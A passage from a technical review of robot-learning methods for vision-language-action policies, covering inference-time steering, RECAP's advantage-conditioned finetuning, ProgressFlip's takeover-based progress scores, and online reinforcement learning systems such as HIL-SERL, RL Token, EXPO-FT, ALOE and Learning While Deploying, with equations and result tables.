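Bahety and colleagues' system uses language in a more promising way than adding the correction to the robot's instruction, which Park and colleagues found ineffective for policies that had never learned to follow such advice. In Bahety and colleagues' system, a vision-language model interprets the explanation. The policy never receives it and only has to propose movements.

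The team trained on five to eight corrections per task in simulation. Finetuning π0.5 on the same corrections helped when the objects were in their original positions, but not when the objects or the scene changed. The programs still worked after either change. On real robots, with three to six corrections per task, the programs completed an average of 61.0% of each task, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method.

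On a simulated coffee-mug task, eight corrections were enough for 84% success. The paper reports 28% for finetuning, but is inconsistent about whether finetuning used the same number of corrections or three times as many.

In another test, the team learned a rule about a coffee machine's steam handle from one correction, then deliberately drove the robot towards the handle in ten new scenes. The system prevented every collision. Since the danger was present in every trial, the test doesn't show how often the rule would interrupt a safe movement. False alarms are a real possibility, because the system sets its threshold at the lowest cost recorded while the gate was open just before a takeover. The programs can't represent forces, so they can't express a rule such as "press more gently".

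### Does steering only select what the policy can already do?

Zhang and Shah acknowledge that their method can only choose among the movements that the policy proposes. Murray and colleagues likewise acknowledge that if a correction lies far outside the policy's abilities, running the flow backwards recovers only the closest movement that the policy can make. Liu and colleagues argue that this reliance on the policy's existing abilities is seldom a problem, because a robot that fails next to an obstacle or on a raised surface usually has the necessary skill already.

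The mathematics behind PreferenceFlow shows the limit clearly. In the ideal case, steering multiplies the base policy's probability for each chunk by a factor that depends on its score:

$$\pi_{\text{steered}}(A \mid o) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(A \mid o)\, e^{F(o,A)/\beta}.$$

Suppose the base policy chooses a good movement 1% of the time and a bad one 99% of the time. If the good movement's $F/\beta$ is 5 higher than the bad one's, its odds rise by a factor of $e^5 \approx 148$, and the steered policy chooses it 60% of the time. If the base policy never chooses the good movement, its probability stays at zero however high its score.

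Several experiments support this. Ranking five samples worked as well as gradient guidance on the insertion tasks, so the frozen policy must often have produced at least one good action chunk in five tries. In the maze, ranking couldn't improve a policy that kept producing the same route.

Selecting among movements a robot already knows can still let it complete unfamiliar tasks. The sponge swap is the best example, because the model could pick up and place a sponge but never managed three moves in the right order. An automatic scorer can also do the selecting instead of a person. If a task takes five decisions and the policy gets each one right 30% of the time, it finishes only 0.2% of attempts. If it samples five options per decision and a perfect scorer chooses among them, it finishes 40%. A low success rate on the whole task is therefore weak evidence that the policy lacks a necessary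 movement.

Some methods can produce movements outside the policy's usual range. Du and Song report that gradient guidance produced behaviours that were rare in the base policy, which picking from samples struggled to do, and created a new behaviour on a real robot. Bahety and colleagues sometimes add straight movements in fixed directions to the policy's own proposals. But the more an action chunk differs from what the policy has learned, the less likely it is to work, as the kitchen and block-stacking experiments showed.

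No experiment described here tests the limit properly. In all of Murray and colleagues' real tasks, for example, the base policy already succeeded at least 13% of the time. A better test would compare steering with finetuning on the same corrections, using a task that needs a movement missing from the training data. The limit probably holds for short movements, but it restricts whole tasks much less.

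### When to steer and when to change the weights

To decide whether steering could fix a failure, engineers can put the robot in the situation where it fails, sample a few dozen action chunks and check whether any would work. If some would, steering can select them. Otherwise, the policy probably needs demonstrations or corrections and a change to its weights. The check takes little effort because software can draw the predicted paths on the camera image, so the robot doesn't have to carry out every chunk. Contact is harder to judge from an image, so for tasks such as insertion the robot may have to try some of the chunks.

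Steering is also the safer choice when other tasks depend on the same model. Murray and colleagues adapted π0.5 to a simulated hammering task and then tested it on five other tasks that it had already mastered:

| Method | Success at hammering | Average on the other five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 40% | 96% |
| FlowDAgger | 84% | 88% |
| Small network that adjusts the finished action | 56% | 69% |
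| Corrections with LoRA | 68% | 30% |
| Full finetuning on demonstrations | 80% | 2% |

Full finetuning improved hammering about as much as FlowDAgger did, but the model lost nearly all its other skills. This was an extreme case, because the training data consisted of 50 hammering demonstrations. Mixing in data from the other tasks would probably have preserved more of those skills. FlowDAgger also lowered success on one of the five tasks from 96% to 56%, because the noise network influenced tasks for which it had no corrections. Engineers can undo this by switching the noise network off for those tasks, but undoing finetuning requires going back to an earlier copy of the weights.

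Finetuning is better when the robot constantly needs the same correction. Sampling five chunks adds computation to every decision, and inserting tokens requires a person's attention for as long as the robot works. A finetuned policy runs at its original speed and needs no scorer, object tracker or extra network that could fail separately.

Steering and finetuning also work well in sequence. Tang and colleagues finetuned π0.5 on demonstrations of each insertion task before they steered it, so their 90.5% is the result of both. Zhang and Shah steered first, then finetuned the base policy on the successful rollouts. In simulation, 656 such rollouts raised the policy's average success without steering by 9.7 percentage points and its success at stacking blocks from 31.3% to 59.2%.

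On real robots, Zhang and Shah found that steered rollouts were about as useful for training as the same number of human demonstrations. They ran only 20 trials for each trained policy, so they could have missed a modest difference. Even so, a robot that succeeds only with steering can produce training data without anyone operating it, and engineers can remove the steering once the finetuned policy no longer needs it.

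## Finetuning on successes, failures and corrections in batches

Most of what a robot records at work is its own behaviour, good and bad, and a person judges the result at the end of each attempt. Engineers can collect a few hundred of these rollouts, add some corrections, retrain the policy on the whole batch and repeat. It is hard to learn from the bad parts without copying them. Physical Intelligence addresses this with RECAP, the method it used to train π\*0.6, a model it released results for in November 2025.

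### What copying the successes leaves out

The simplest approach, filtered copying, discards the failed rollouts and finetunes the policy on the successful ones. Many failed rollouts went well until a single bad grasp, so they contain good examples of the earlier steps. They are also the only record of which movements lead to failure. The successful rollouts include fumbles that didn't prevent success, and the policy learns to repeat them.

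Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) is a finer filter. It copies every action, but multiplies the training loss by a weight that grows with the action's advantage $A$:

$$w = e^{A/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.05$, an action with an advantage of +0.05 has a weight of 2.7 and one with an advantage of −0.07 has a weight of 0.25, so the better action counts 11 times as much. Amin and colleagues object that this still amounts to filtering, because much of the data gets very little weight. Another problem is that the network still learns, if only weakly, to produce the bad actions that remain, and nothing marks them as bad.

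### Why policy gradients suit flow policies badly

Reinforcement learning can use failures directly by making bad actions less probable. The most common method of this kind, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), compares the probability of a recorded action under the policy in training with its probability under the policy that collected the data:

$$\rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid o)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid o)}.$$

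Training raises $\rho$ for actions with a positive advantage and lowers it for the others, but keeps it close to 1 so that one batch can't change the policy too much.

A flow policy provides neither probability, a difficulty *VLAW* (2026) also cites. Engineers can estimate the ratio from the policy's training error, but small changes in the error produce large changes in the ratio. A common estimate assumes the error follows a bell curve with a spread of 1. Reducing the squared error by 0.01 on each of the 320 numbers in a Toyota-sized chunk then multiplies the estimated probability by $e^{1.6} \approx 5$. PPO usually limits the change to about 20%.

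PPO also needs new rollouts from the current policy after every few updates. A simulator can supply them, but a handful of real robots can't, and demonstrations and corrections come from people, not the current policy. These obstacles may not be permanent. *Learning to Fold* (2026), which describes a prizewinning entry in a robot folding competition, mentions promising adaptations of PPO to flow policies, and its author calls the choice of other methods a subjective bet.

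### RECAP: turning verdicts into values

RECAP stands for "RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies". It replaces the policy gradient with a form of copying:

1. A value function estimates how well each recorded moment was going.
2. Software labels each action positive or negative, depending on its advantage.
3. The policy trains on all the actions, with the label as an extra input.
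4. At run time, the label is always "positive".

RECAP turns each success-or-failure verdict into the reward introduced earlier, which is −1 for every step and a large penalty at the end of a failure. The team divides the values by the task's maximum length so that they lie between −1 and 0. A value of −0.2 means the robot is expected to need another fifth of the maximum time, while a rollout that is sure to fail has a value near −1.

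The value function is a vision-language model with 670 million weights. The policy is much larger, with a four-billion-weight backbone and 860 million more weights for generating actions. For each moment in a recorded rollout, software adds up the rewards from there to the end and finds which of 201 bins the total falls into. The value function learns to predict that bin from the camera images and the instruction. Its output is a probability $p_b$ for every bin, and the value is the average of the bins' values $v_b$:

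$$V(o) = \sum_{b=1}^{201} p_b(o)\, v_b.$$

If the network gives a 75% probability to −0.2 (a quick success) and 25% to −1 (a failure), the value is −0.40.

This helps trace a failure back to its cause. Amin and colleagues give the example of a robot that can't insert a portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee grounds, into an espresso machine because it picked the portafilter up at the wrong angle earlier. If similar grasps have usually led to failure, the value should fall at the grasp, before the robot reaches the machine.

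The value function can also memorise its training rollouts, a failure that is easy to miss. It can then recognise a failed rollout from the first image and assign it a low value throughout. Because the value doesn't drop at the mistake, the advantages contain no useful information. Amin and colleagues mix in images and text from the web to reduce this risk. Other groups have had the same problem. Kripner and Straka (2026) had to switch to a smaller value function in *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, and *SimPT* (2026) reports that labels designed to counter overfitting raised the number of successful cable insertions from 18 to 24 out of 25.

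### Labelling each action

RECAP uses the advantage formula given earlier with $N=50$. The robot receives 50 commands per second, so the advantage is the sum of the rewards over one second plus the change in value over that second.

Suppose a task has a maximum length of 1,000 steps, so that 50 steps cost 0.05. The value is −0.40 before the robot grasps a cup and −0.30 one second later. The advantage is

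$$-0.05 - 0.30 + 0.40 = +0.05.$$

The robot spent 0.05 and got 0.10 closer to the end, so it did better than expected. If the cup slips and the value falls to −0.42, the advantage is

$$-0.05 - 0.42 + 0.40 = -0.07.$$

The tasks in the experiments are much longer. A 200-second limit allows 10,000 steps, so one second lowers the value by only 0.005. A small error in the value function can therefore change the label.

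The boundary between positive and negative isn't zero. For each task, the team chose a threshold according to how much of the data it wanted to label positive:

| Stage | Share with a positive label |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, on demonstrations | About 30% |
| Finetuning, on the robot's own rollouts | About 40% |
| Finetuning on T-shirts and shorts | About 10% |

In the example, an advantage of +0.05 gets a positive label at the 40% setting only if it is in the top 40% of advantages in that round. The T-shirt policy already succeeded most of the time but was slow, so the team raised the threshold until mostly the fastest progress got a positive label.

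These shares come from the appendix to the November 2025 version. The main text instead describes the pretraining threshold as the 30th percentile of the predicted *values*, a difference that matters to anyone reimplementing the method. Kripner and Straka set their threshold at the 30th percentile of the advantages, which gave a positive label to 48% of the steps in failed rollouts. Their version did not measurably improve on plain copying.

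### Training on every action

The policy receives the label as text, either "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", just before it generates its actions. The flow part of the policy keeps its ordinary training loss, which doesn't require the probability of an action. The network learns to reproduce good actions after the positive label and bad actions after the negative one, so it can learn from a failed rollout without making the mistake part of its normal behaviour.

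To see how much the label can help, suppose the robot picks up the portafilter at a good angle 60% of the time. The value function is imperfect, and labels 80% of the good grasps and 20% of the bad ones positive. Among the grasps with a positive label, the share of good ones is

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.8}{0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.2} \approx 0.86.$$

A policy that has learned this data well will therefore choose a good angle 86% of the time when its input is "positive". If the labels were random, the rate would stay at 60%.

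The team also left out the label for a random 30% of the training examples, so the same network can run with or without it. This makes it possible to exaggerate the difference between the directions $v_\theta$ that the network outputs in the two cases, a technique from image generation called classifier-free guidance:

$$v = v_\theta(\text{no label}) + \beta\,\big[v_\theta(\text{positive}) - v_\theta(\text{no label})\big].$$

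With $\beta = 1$, this is the policy with the positive label. In terms of probabilities, a larger $\beta$ corresponds to

$$\hat\pi(a \mid o) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid o)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid I, o)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid o)}\right)^{\beta},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the mixture of people and earlier policies that produced the data and $I$ is the positive label. Setting $\beta = 2$ in the portafilter example raises the share of good grasps from 86% to 96%. High settings can drive the robot to extreme, overly aggressive movements, however, so Amin and colleagues ran most tests with $\beta = 1$ and relied on the threshold instead.

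*Learning to Fold* points out that AWR and RECAP, like most steering methods, only shift probability towards good actions that the policy already produces. RECAP relies on the policy's randomness or a person's corrections to find new actions.

### Why corrections always count as positive

RECAP gives every action in a saved correction a positive label, whatever its estimated advantage. In the example with the slipping cup, an operator may take over and back the gripper away to try again. This leaves the robot further from finishing, so the value could well fall to −0.42 and the advantage would again be −0.07. A label based on the advantage would teach the policy that backing away is bad, whereas the positive label teaches it to back away, just as DAgger teaches a policy to copy an expert's actions.

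The rule assumes that the operator always does something worth copying, so a clumsy correction also enters the data as an example to follow. Amin and colleagues accept that good corrections aren't guaranteed, because taking over disrupts the robot's movement and even experts vary in quality. They use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and to show the robot solutions it would not have found. For finer qualities, especially speed, they rely on the robot's own rollouts.

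A takeover also makes a rollout's final outcome harder to interpret. If the operator rescues an attempt and it succeeds, training may reinforce the mistakes that made the rescue necessary. If the attempt fails anyway, training may penalize a good correction. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs from Sparse Episode Outcomes* (2026) proposes applying the outcome only to the parts of a rollout that the policy controlled, and training the policy separately to imitate the operator's actions.

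### The full training loop

RECAP begins before anyone has chosen a particular task. The team trained a value function on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots, then pretrained the policy on the same data with advantage labels. For each new task, the steps are:

1. Finetune the policy on demonstrations of the task, all with a positive label.
2. Run it on the robot, record whether each rollout succeeded and, if useful, have an operator correct it.
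3. Finetune the value function on all the data collected for the task so far.
4. Relabel the data and finetune the policy on it.
5. Return to step 2 with the new policy.

In steps 3 and 4, both networks start again from their pretrained weights instead of the previous round's. Amin and colleagues found that this helped prevent drift over several rounds, though they do not report a comparison. A round of finetuning took about 200 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s on average, ranging from 20 to 520 depending on the task. The finished policy runs as fast as an ordinary one because the value function isn't needed on the robot.

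### Results on laundry, espresso and boxes

The team tested RECAP on a two-armed robot, and human raters judged every rollout against several criteria, which the team combined into a single verdict. For each task, it collected the following data:

| Task | Time limit | Autonomous rollouts | Rollouts with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold T-shirts and shorts | 200 s | 300 per round, two rounds | None |
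| Fold varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts | 500 s | 450 | 287 |
| Make a double espresso | 200 s | 414, one round | 429 |
| Fold, label and stack a cardboard box | 600 s | 600 per round, two rounds | 360 per round |

The 300 laundry rollouts are the total across four robots. The team left out corrections for this task because operators struggle to improve on the policy once it folds almost as fast as they do.

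The fairest way to measure the loop is to compare the final policy with the same model after step 1, when it had learned only from demonstrations. On the varied laundry and espresso tasks, throughput more than doubled and the failure rate fell by about half. On T-shirts and shorts, where nearly all attempts already succeeded, throughput rose by 50% over two rounds. On box assembly, throughput fell after the first round, then doubled in the second, and the final policy folded and labelled about 90% of boxes in time. Success was above 90% on every task except the varied laundry.

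The policy also made espresso for 13 hours without a break and assembled and labelled 59 boxes for a chocolate factory. These runs show endurance, but the controlled comparisons are better evidence for the method. Those comparisons all tested the robot where it had collected its data, so they don't show whether the gains carry over to a new kitchen or factory.

On T-shirts and shorts, the team also trained policies with AWR and PPO on the same rollouts. RECAP had by far the highest throughput. AWR reached a reasonable success rate, but its policy was much slower. PPO was stable only when the team kept the policy extremely close to its starting point, and it struggled to improve on the demonstrations. Part of RECAP's lead may come from pretraining rather than finetuning, because AWR and PPO started from π0.6, which was pretrained without advantage labels. Still, the result agrees with Torne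 and colleagues' simulated experiment, described earlier, in which a policy that took scores as an input far outperformed one trained with more weight on high-scoring rollouts.

The team also trained a policy for this task on the demonstrations and corrections without the autonomous rollouts, and it did worse than the full method. Amin and colleagues say that the relative value of corrections and autonomous data depends on the task, but that using both usually works best.

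Amin and colleagues tested whether RECAP can remove one specific fault. The robot had to fold a T-shirt with its collar facing up, from a starting position in which it often got this wrong. After two rounds of 600 rollouts, it succeeded 97% of the time. They present this as learning from autonomous rollouts alone, but the appendix to the 2025 version lists about 1,000 autonomous rollouts and 658 with corrections for the same experiment. The 97% is therefore poor evidence that verdicts are enough by themselves. The two rounds on T-shirts and shorts are better evidence, because nobody corrected the robot there, according to both the main text and the appendix.

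Amin and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the number of bins, the thresholds and the rule for corrections because these settings worked, without systematically testing alternatives. People still have to judge the rollouts and reset the scene, and the robot learns nothing between batches.

### ProgressFlip: reading progress from takeovers

RECAP has to infer where a rollout went wrong from a single label of success or failure, which gets harder as tasks get longer. When an operator takes over, the timing of the takeover already marks where the problem is. *ProgressFlip* (Gu, Hu et al., 2026) uses this timing as a label, without extra annotation. The robot is usually stuck or making things worse just before a takeover, and the person is putting things right just afterwards, so progress should be zero or negative before the takeover and positive after it.

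Their model receives two moments from the same rollout, $o_i$ and $o_j$, along with the instruction. It predicts how many frames of normal work separate them, up to a maximum of $H$, and divides by $H$ to give a progress score $\Delta$ between −1 and 1. With $H = 64$, two moments 32 frames apart in a good demonstration should score +0.5. The training data consist of three kinds of pair:

- In demonstrations and in the operator's part of a takeover, the correct answer is the actual number of frames between the two moments.
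- The same demonstration pairs in reverse order have the corresponding negative number as their answer.
- In the robot's part of a step that ended in a takeover, the answer only has to be negative.

For the robot's failures, the loss is

$$\max(0,\ \Delta + 0.1).$$

A prediction of +0.2 receives a penalty of 0.3, while any prediction below −0.1 receives none. The team avoided an exact target because some failures, such as knocking over a glass, reverse the robot's progress, while others, such as hovering above it, only stop it. When the team tried exact negative targets on a table-clearing task, the model's ability to tell the moments before a takeover from those after it dropped from 92% to 60%, where 50% is chance.

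To score an action, the model compares the current frame with the one 32 frames later. If an operator takes over in between, the comparison stops at the takeover so that the robot doesn't get credit for the operator's correction. Without this rule, the average score just before takeovers in a cocktail-making task rose from −0.16 to +0.15, which means that actions leading to failure were, on average, scored as progress.

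Gu and colleagues then finetune the policy by weighted copying, not with labels as in RECAP. Each frame's weight has two factors:

$$w = \left(1 + \frac{d}{\bar d}\right) e^{\Delta}, \qquad d = \frac{\text{failures in this step} + 1}{\text{attempts that reached it} + 2}.$$

The first factor favours steps where the robot often fails, and the second favours actions that make progress. In the first factor, $\bar d$ is the average difficulty over all frames. If 38 attempts reached a step and operators had to take over in 19 of them, its difficulty is (19 + 1)/(38 + 2) = 0.5. If 98 attempts reached another step and one failed there, its difficulty is 0.02. With an average of 0.1, the first factor is 6 for the hard step and 1.2 for the easy one. Plain copying weights each step by how long it lasts, so a brief but critical grasp gets little weight.

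The team tested this on two long tasks with a two-armed robot: making a whiskey sour (17 steps) and clearing a table (21 steps). All the policies were finetuned versions of π0, and each had 30 attempts per task:

| Training method | Whiskey sour | Table | Total successes (of 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy demonstrations only | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| HG-DAgger: add the takeover data, all frames equal | 9 | 14 | 23 |
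| AWR with ProgressFlip's scores | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| RA-BC, which filters and reweights by the same scores | 14 | 20 | 34 |
| Both factors, with scores from STEAM | 18 | 19 | 37 |
| Both factors, with ProgressFlip's scores | 23 | 27 | 50 |

STEAM is an earlier progress model that learned about failure only from demonstrations played backwards. The AWR version is the full method without the difficulty factor, and it was hardly better than giving every frame the same weight. Adding the difficulty factor, which is based on counting where people took over, almost doubled the number of successes. Using STEAM's scores in the same method led to 13 fewer successes, so the quality of the scores mattered too. Across these tasks and four simulated ones, the average success rate was 70.8% with ProgressFlip and 59.2% with STEAM.

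Gu and colleagues compared ProgressFlip and RECAP only as predictors of progress, so the results don't show whether ProgressFlip trains better policies. On the real tasks, ProgressFlip scored a moment after a takeover higher than one just before it 70% of the time, compared with 52% for RECAP's value function. This test is built around takeovers, which ProgressFlip was trained on.

ProgressFlip requires the start and end of each step. An AI agent writes scripts to find these boundaries, mostly from when the grippers open and close. People first have to describe the steps, though, and they had to check six of 40 cocktail rollouts by hand. The method also treats everything between the start of a step and the takeover as failure, even if the robot approached the object correctly before the object slipped. This probably does little harm when a step lasts about eight seconds, as in the cocktail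 task, but it could do more in longer steps.

The timing of takeovers matters most. In a simulated pouring task, operators had to step in before any liquid spilled, so the data contained few clear failures for the model to learn from, and ProgressFlip did no better than STEAM (both 52%). Later takeovers would give a better training signal, but some failures, such as spilling boiling water, are too dangerous to allow.

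## Finetuning while the robots are running

Under RECAP, the policy doesn't change until engineers have collected a few hundred rollouts and retrained it. The alternative is to run two programs at the same time. One controls the robot and records what happens. The other, the learner, keeps updating a copy of the policy from these records and regularly sends new weights to the robot. A correction can then affect the robot's behaviour a few attempts later.

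The records go into a replay buffer as short steps called transitions. Each transition holds an observation, the action taken, the reward and the next observation. Many transitions come from older versions of the policy or from a person, so training requires an off-policy method, which can learn from actions that the current policy didn't choose.

RECAP's value function scores situations. The critics in this section mostly score an action in a situation: $Q(o, A)$ estimates the rewards still to come if the robot carries out $A$ now and then follows its policy. The learner trains the critic to match the target

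$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(o', A'),$$

where $r$ is the reward collected during $A$, $o'$ is the next observation, $A'$ is the next action, and $\gamma$ is a discount slightly below 1. Suppose that success earns a reward of 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99. The last action before success has a target of 1, the one before it 0.99, and so on, as each round of updates carries the news of the success one action further back. The critic can also join up different attempts. If one rollout brings a plug to the edge of a socket and another starts there and succeeds, the first one's actions gain value too.

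Two choices separate the methods below: which next action $A'$ they assume, and how the policy makes use of the scores.

### HIL-SERL: the loop with a small policy

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, built the system that most later work starts from, HIL-SERL. It trains a small network for a single task, with an image encoder pretrained on ordinary photographs. For each task, the team did the following:

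1. They recorded about 1,200 examples of finished and unfinished states, which took around five minutes, and trained a classifier on them to detect success.
2. They recorded 20 to 30 demonstrations and put them in a demonstration buffer.
3. They ran the policy on the robot while an operator corrected it with a 3D mouse, often at first and then less and less.
4. Throughout, the learner drew half of each training batch from the demonstration buffer and half from a second buffer of recent experience.

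The operator's corrections went into both buffers and the policy's own actions only into the second, so the learner saw each correction more often than an ordinary step. Here $A'$ is a single action from the current policy. The policy's loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_\pi = -\mathbb{E}\big[Q(o, a)\big] - \alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi),$$

which rewards it for actions that the critic scores highly and, through the entropy $\mathcal{H}$, for keeping its actions varied enough to explore.

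HIL-SERL's policies reached 100% success on all 12 tasks, including inserting a memory card and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. Training took 1 to 2.5 hours for eleven of the tasks and six hours for fitting a timing belt. Policies trained to imitate a similar amount of human data averaged 49.7% success and took 9.6 seconds per attempt, compared with 5.4 seconds for HIL-SERL.

Each of these policies can do one task from a limited range of starting positions. In the *EXPO-FT* experiments, which used a much wider range, HIL-SERL averaged only 5.5 successes in 30 trials across four tasks. It also failed on a robot that takes 50 commands a second instead of 10, where a ten-second insertion requires 500 decisions and the reward for success has to propagate back through them.

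### RL Token: a small network beside a frozen model

A pretrained VLA handles varied starting positions better, but its billions of weights are too many to update after every attempt. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) kept the VLA frozen during practice and instead trained a small network beside it, using the same kind of learning as HIL-SERL.

They first finetuned π0.6 on one to ten hours of demonstrations per task. They also trained an encoder to compress the model's internal features into one short vector, the RL token, and a decoder to reconstruct the features from that vector. The token therefore keeps much of what the model extracts from the images, in a form that a small network can use.

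During practice, the VLA proposes a chunk $\tilde{A}$, and a small network called the actor turns it into the chunk $A$ that the robot carries out. Each chunk covers ten steps, or a fifth of a second, so the 500 decisions become 50. The critic's target assumes that the actor also chooses the next chunk. The actor's loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -Q(x, A) + \beta\,\|A - \tilde{A}\|^2,$$

where $x$ is the RL token plus the position of the arm. Take a single number in the chunk, and suppose that the critic's score rises by 0.4 for each unit of change. With $\beta = 1$, the best change is 0.2, and with $\beta = 2$ it is 0.1. The actor therefore stays near the VLA's proposal unless the critic gives it a good reason to leave. In half of the training examples, the team replaced the proposal in the actor's input with zeros so that the actor couldn't simply learn to copy it.

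When an operator takes over, their actions replace both $A$ and $\tilde{A}$ in the buffer. Replacing $\tilde{A}$ makes the penalty pull the actor towards the operator's actions instead of the VLA's.

The operator also decides when to hand control from the VLA to the actor. The actor practises only the hardest 5 to 20 seconds of each task, and the VLA does the rest. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) trained on four tasks for 400 to 1,000 episodes each, or between 15 minutes and five hours of robot data. Resets and other overhead made the total time longer. Ethernet insertion, for example, needed 15 minutes of data but took two hours.

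Success at driving a tiny screw rose from 20% to 65%. The VLA already inserted the Ethernet plug fairly reliably, so the gain there was in speed. The median insertion time fell from 4.6 seconds to 1.3, compared with 2.9 for the human demonstrations. The robot had learned to press and wiggle the plug when it caught on the housing, which nobody had demonstrated. On the same task, DAgger and DSRL reached similar success rates but improved speed much less, because DAgger copies people at their own pace and DSRL is limited to movements that the VLA already makes.

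### EXPO-FT: small edits and a choice among candidates

*EXPO-FT* also has a small network that adjusts the VLA's chunks, but it keeps training the VLA as well. The VLA, π0.5, continues to learn by copying, with its usual loss. A separate edit policy proposes a change $\hat{A}$ to each chunk, with every number limited to a small range. Its loss over the executed steps is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\big[Q(o, A + \hat{A}) - \alpha \log \pi_{\text{edit}}(\hat{A} \mid o, A)\big],$$

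where the second term again encourages variety. No gradient has to pass through the VLA.

At each decision, the VLA samples several chunks, the edit policy makes an altered version of each, and the robot carries out whichever chunk the critic scores highest. For example, an edited chunk that scores 0.70 is chosen over its original at 0.62. Because the originals remain candidates, a bad edit does no harm as long as the critic scores it below its original. The critic's target uses the same rule to select $A'$, the highest-scoring candidate at the next observation. If an operator corrects part of a chunk, the critic learns from the mixed chunk, as described earlier.

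The team tested eight tasks, such as flipping a toy egg, hanging string lights and potting a pool ball. They first finetuned the VLA on demonstrations until it succeeded at least about 40% of the time. After an average of 19.1 minutes of practice (14 to 35 across tasks), the policies succeeded in all 30 trials on every task. The starting policies averaged 20.5 successes and HG-DAgger averaged 22.1. On the pool shot, HG-DAgger did worse than the policy it started from, with 14 successes compared with 23. DSRL averaged 19 on the four tasks where the team tried it.

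A policy with a true success rate of 90% would get 30 out of 30 about one time in 24, so a single perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. Eight perfect scores in a row are unlikely unless the average rate is above 98%. The 19.1 minutes do not include the demonstrations, though, and people still had to reset many of the scenes and write a success detector for each task, such as one that counts sweets by pixel colour.

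### ALOE: judging the current policy from mixed data

Training a critic on a buffer that mixes people's actions with those of old policies can make its scores wrong for the current policy. Suppose that last week's policy usually dropped a phone after picking it up by the edge, and this week's policy has learned to regrip. A critic trained on recorded outcomes will still give an edge grip a low score. It can also score a bad grip too highly if an operator used to rescue it and the current policy can't. Yang and colleagues designed ALOE to avoid both errors by basing the critic's scores on what the current policy would do next.

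Their target for a chunk of $h$ steps is

$$y = \sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k} + \gamma^h\, Q(o_{t+h}, A'), \qquad A' \sim \pi_\theta,$$

so the next chunk comes from the VLA as it is now, whoever acted next in the recording. They train at least two critics and use the lowest score, because critics tend to disagree about unfamiliar actions and the lowest score is the safest guess. The advantage is the score of the recorded chunk minus the average score of chunks sampled from the current policy. ALOE then finetunes π0.5 by AWR's weighted copying, but limits how much one chunk can count:

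$$w = \exp\big(\text{clip}(A^{\pi}/\beta,\,-\epsilon,\,\epsilon)\big).$$

Corrections receive weights in the same way, whereas RECAP treats every correction as good.

ALOE does not update continuously. Each round ends once the buffer has gained 50 successful attempts, or about 100 for the hardest task, assembling the contents of a phone box. The learner then takes 10,000 steps on the critic and 5,000 on the policy. Yang and colleagues count successes instead of hours, but the assembly task takes about 80 seconds, so three rounds imply more than six hours of successful attempts alone. The success rates on that task, in percent, were:

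| After round | ALOE | AWR | RECAP | DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (copying only) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 65 | 60 | 55 | 20 |
| 2 | 75 | 55 | 50 | 40 |
| 3 | 95 | 80 | 70 | 55 |

Over the same period, the share of recorded frames under human control fell from 81.2% to 6.0%. On the other three tasks, ALOE finished at 80% for packing a phone, 58.7% for folding laundry and 87% for sorting products, each with 60 trials. AWR reached 65%, 52.2% and 80%. DAgger reached 43.3%, 43% and 82%, so the gap between DAgger and ALOE in sorting could be due to chance.

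The critic accounts for much of the gain. When the team hid the action from it, so that it could score only situations, average success on these three tasks fell from 75% to 65%.

### Learning While Deploying: one policy, 16 robots

The methods described so far train a separate policy for each task. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one policy for eight tasks on 16 two-armed robots from the Chinese company AgiBot. Four tasks involve restocking a shop. The other four, which typically take three to five minutes each, are brewing tea, making juice, mixing a cocktail and packing shoes.

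**The critic.** Success earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. One action chunk lasts a second, so a four-minute task has about 240 chunks and a single reward at the end. The target for a chunk is

$$y = r + \gamma^{H}\,\text{Quant}_\tau\big(V(o')\big).$$

Here $V$ is a network that predicts the distribution of the critic's scores, rather than a single number, for the actions people and robots have taken in such a situation. The target uses the $\tau$-quantile of this distribution, the score that a share $\tau$ of those actions do not exceed. If 70% of the recorded actions score 0.2 and 30% score 0.9, the average is 0.41, but the 0.8-quantile is 0.9. This target trains the critic as if the robot's next action will be one of the better recorded ones. It leaves out actions that are absent from the data, because their scores would be guesses.

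A high $\tau$ is risky where the network is unsure, so the team lowers it as the predictions spread out:

$$\tau = \tau_{\text{base}} - 0.3\,\mathcal{H},$$

within fixed limits, where the entropy $\mathcal{H}$ is 0 if the network is certain and 1 if it has no idea. The base value is 0.6 for the first stage of training and 0.9 once the robots are running. At an entropy of 0.5, $\tau$ is therefore 0.45 in the first stage and 0.75 in the second.

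**The policy.** ALOE uses its critic only to weight recorded actions. Wang and colleagues also use the critic's gradient, which indicates how to change a chunk to improve its score. Sending this gradient back through all the steps of a large flow policy is slow and unstable. Their solution, Q-learning with adjoint matching, runs the calculation on a frozen copy of the policy:

1. The frozen copy turns noise into a chunk, and the learner keeps the half-finished chunks along the way.
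2. The learner computes the critic's gradient at the finished chunk.
3. It carries this gradient back along the stored path, which gives a correction $g_s$ for each noise level $s$.
4. It trains the policy to output the frozen copy's direction plus the correction.

In symbols, the policy learns

$$v_\theta \approx v_{\text{ref}} + \frac{\sigma_s^2}{2}\, g_s, \qquad g_1 = \frac{1}{\lambda}\nabla_A Q(o, A^1),$$

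where $\sigma_s$ follows a fixed schedule and a larger $\lambda$ keeps the policy closer to the copy. PreferenceFlow adds a similar gradient every time the robot acts. Here the policy learns the correction once, and the robot doesn't need the critic at all.

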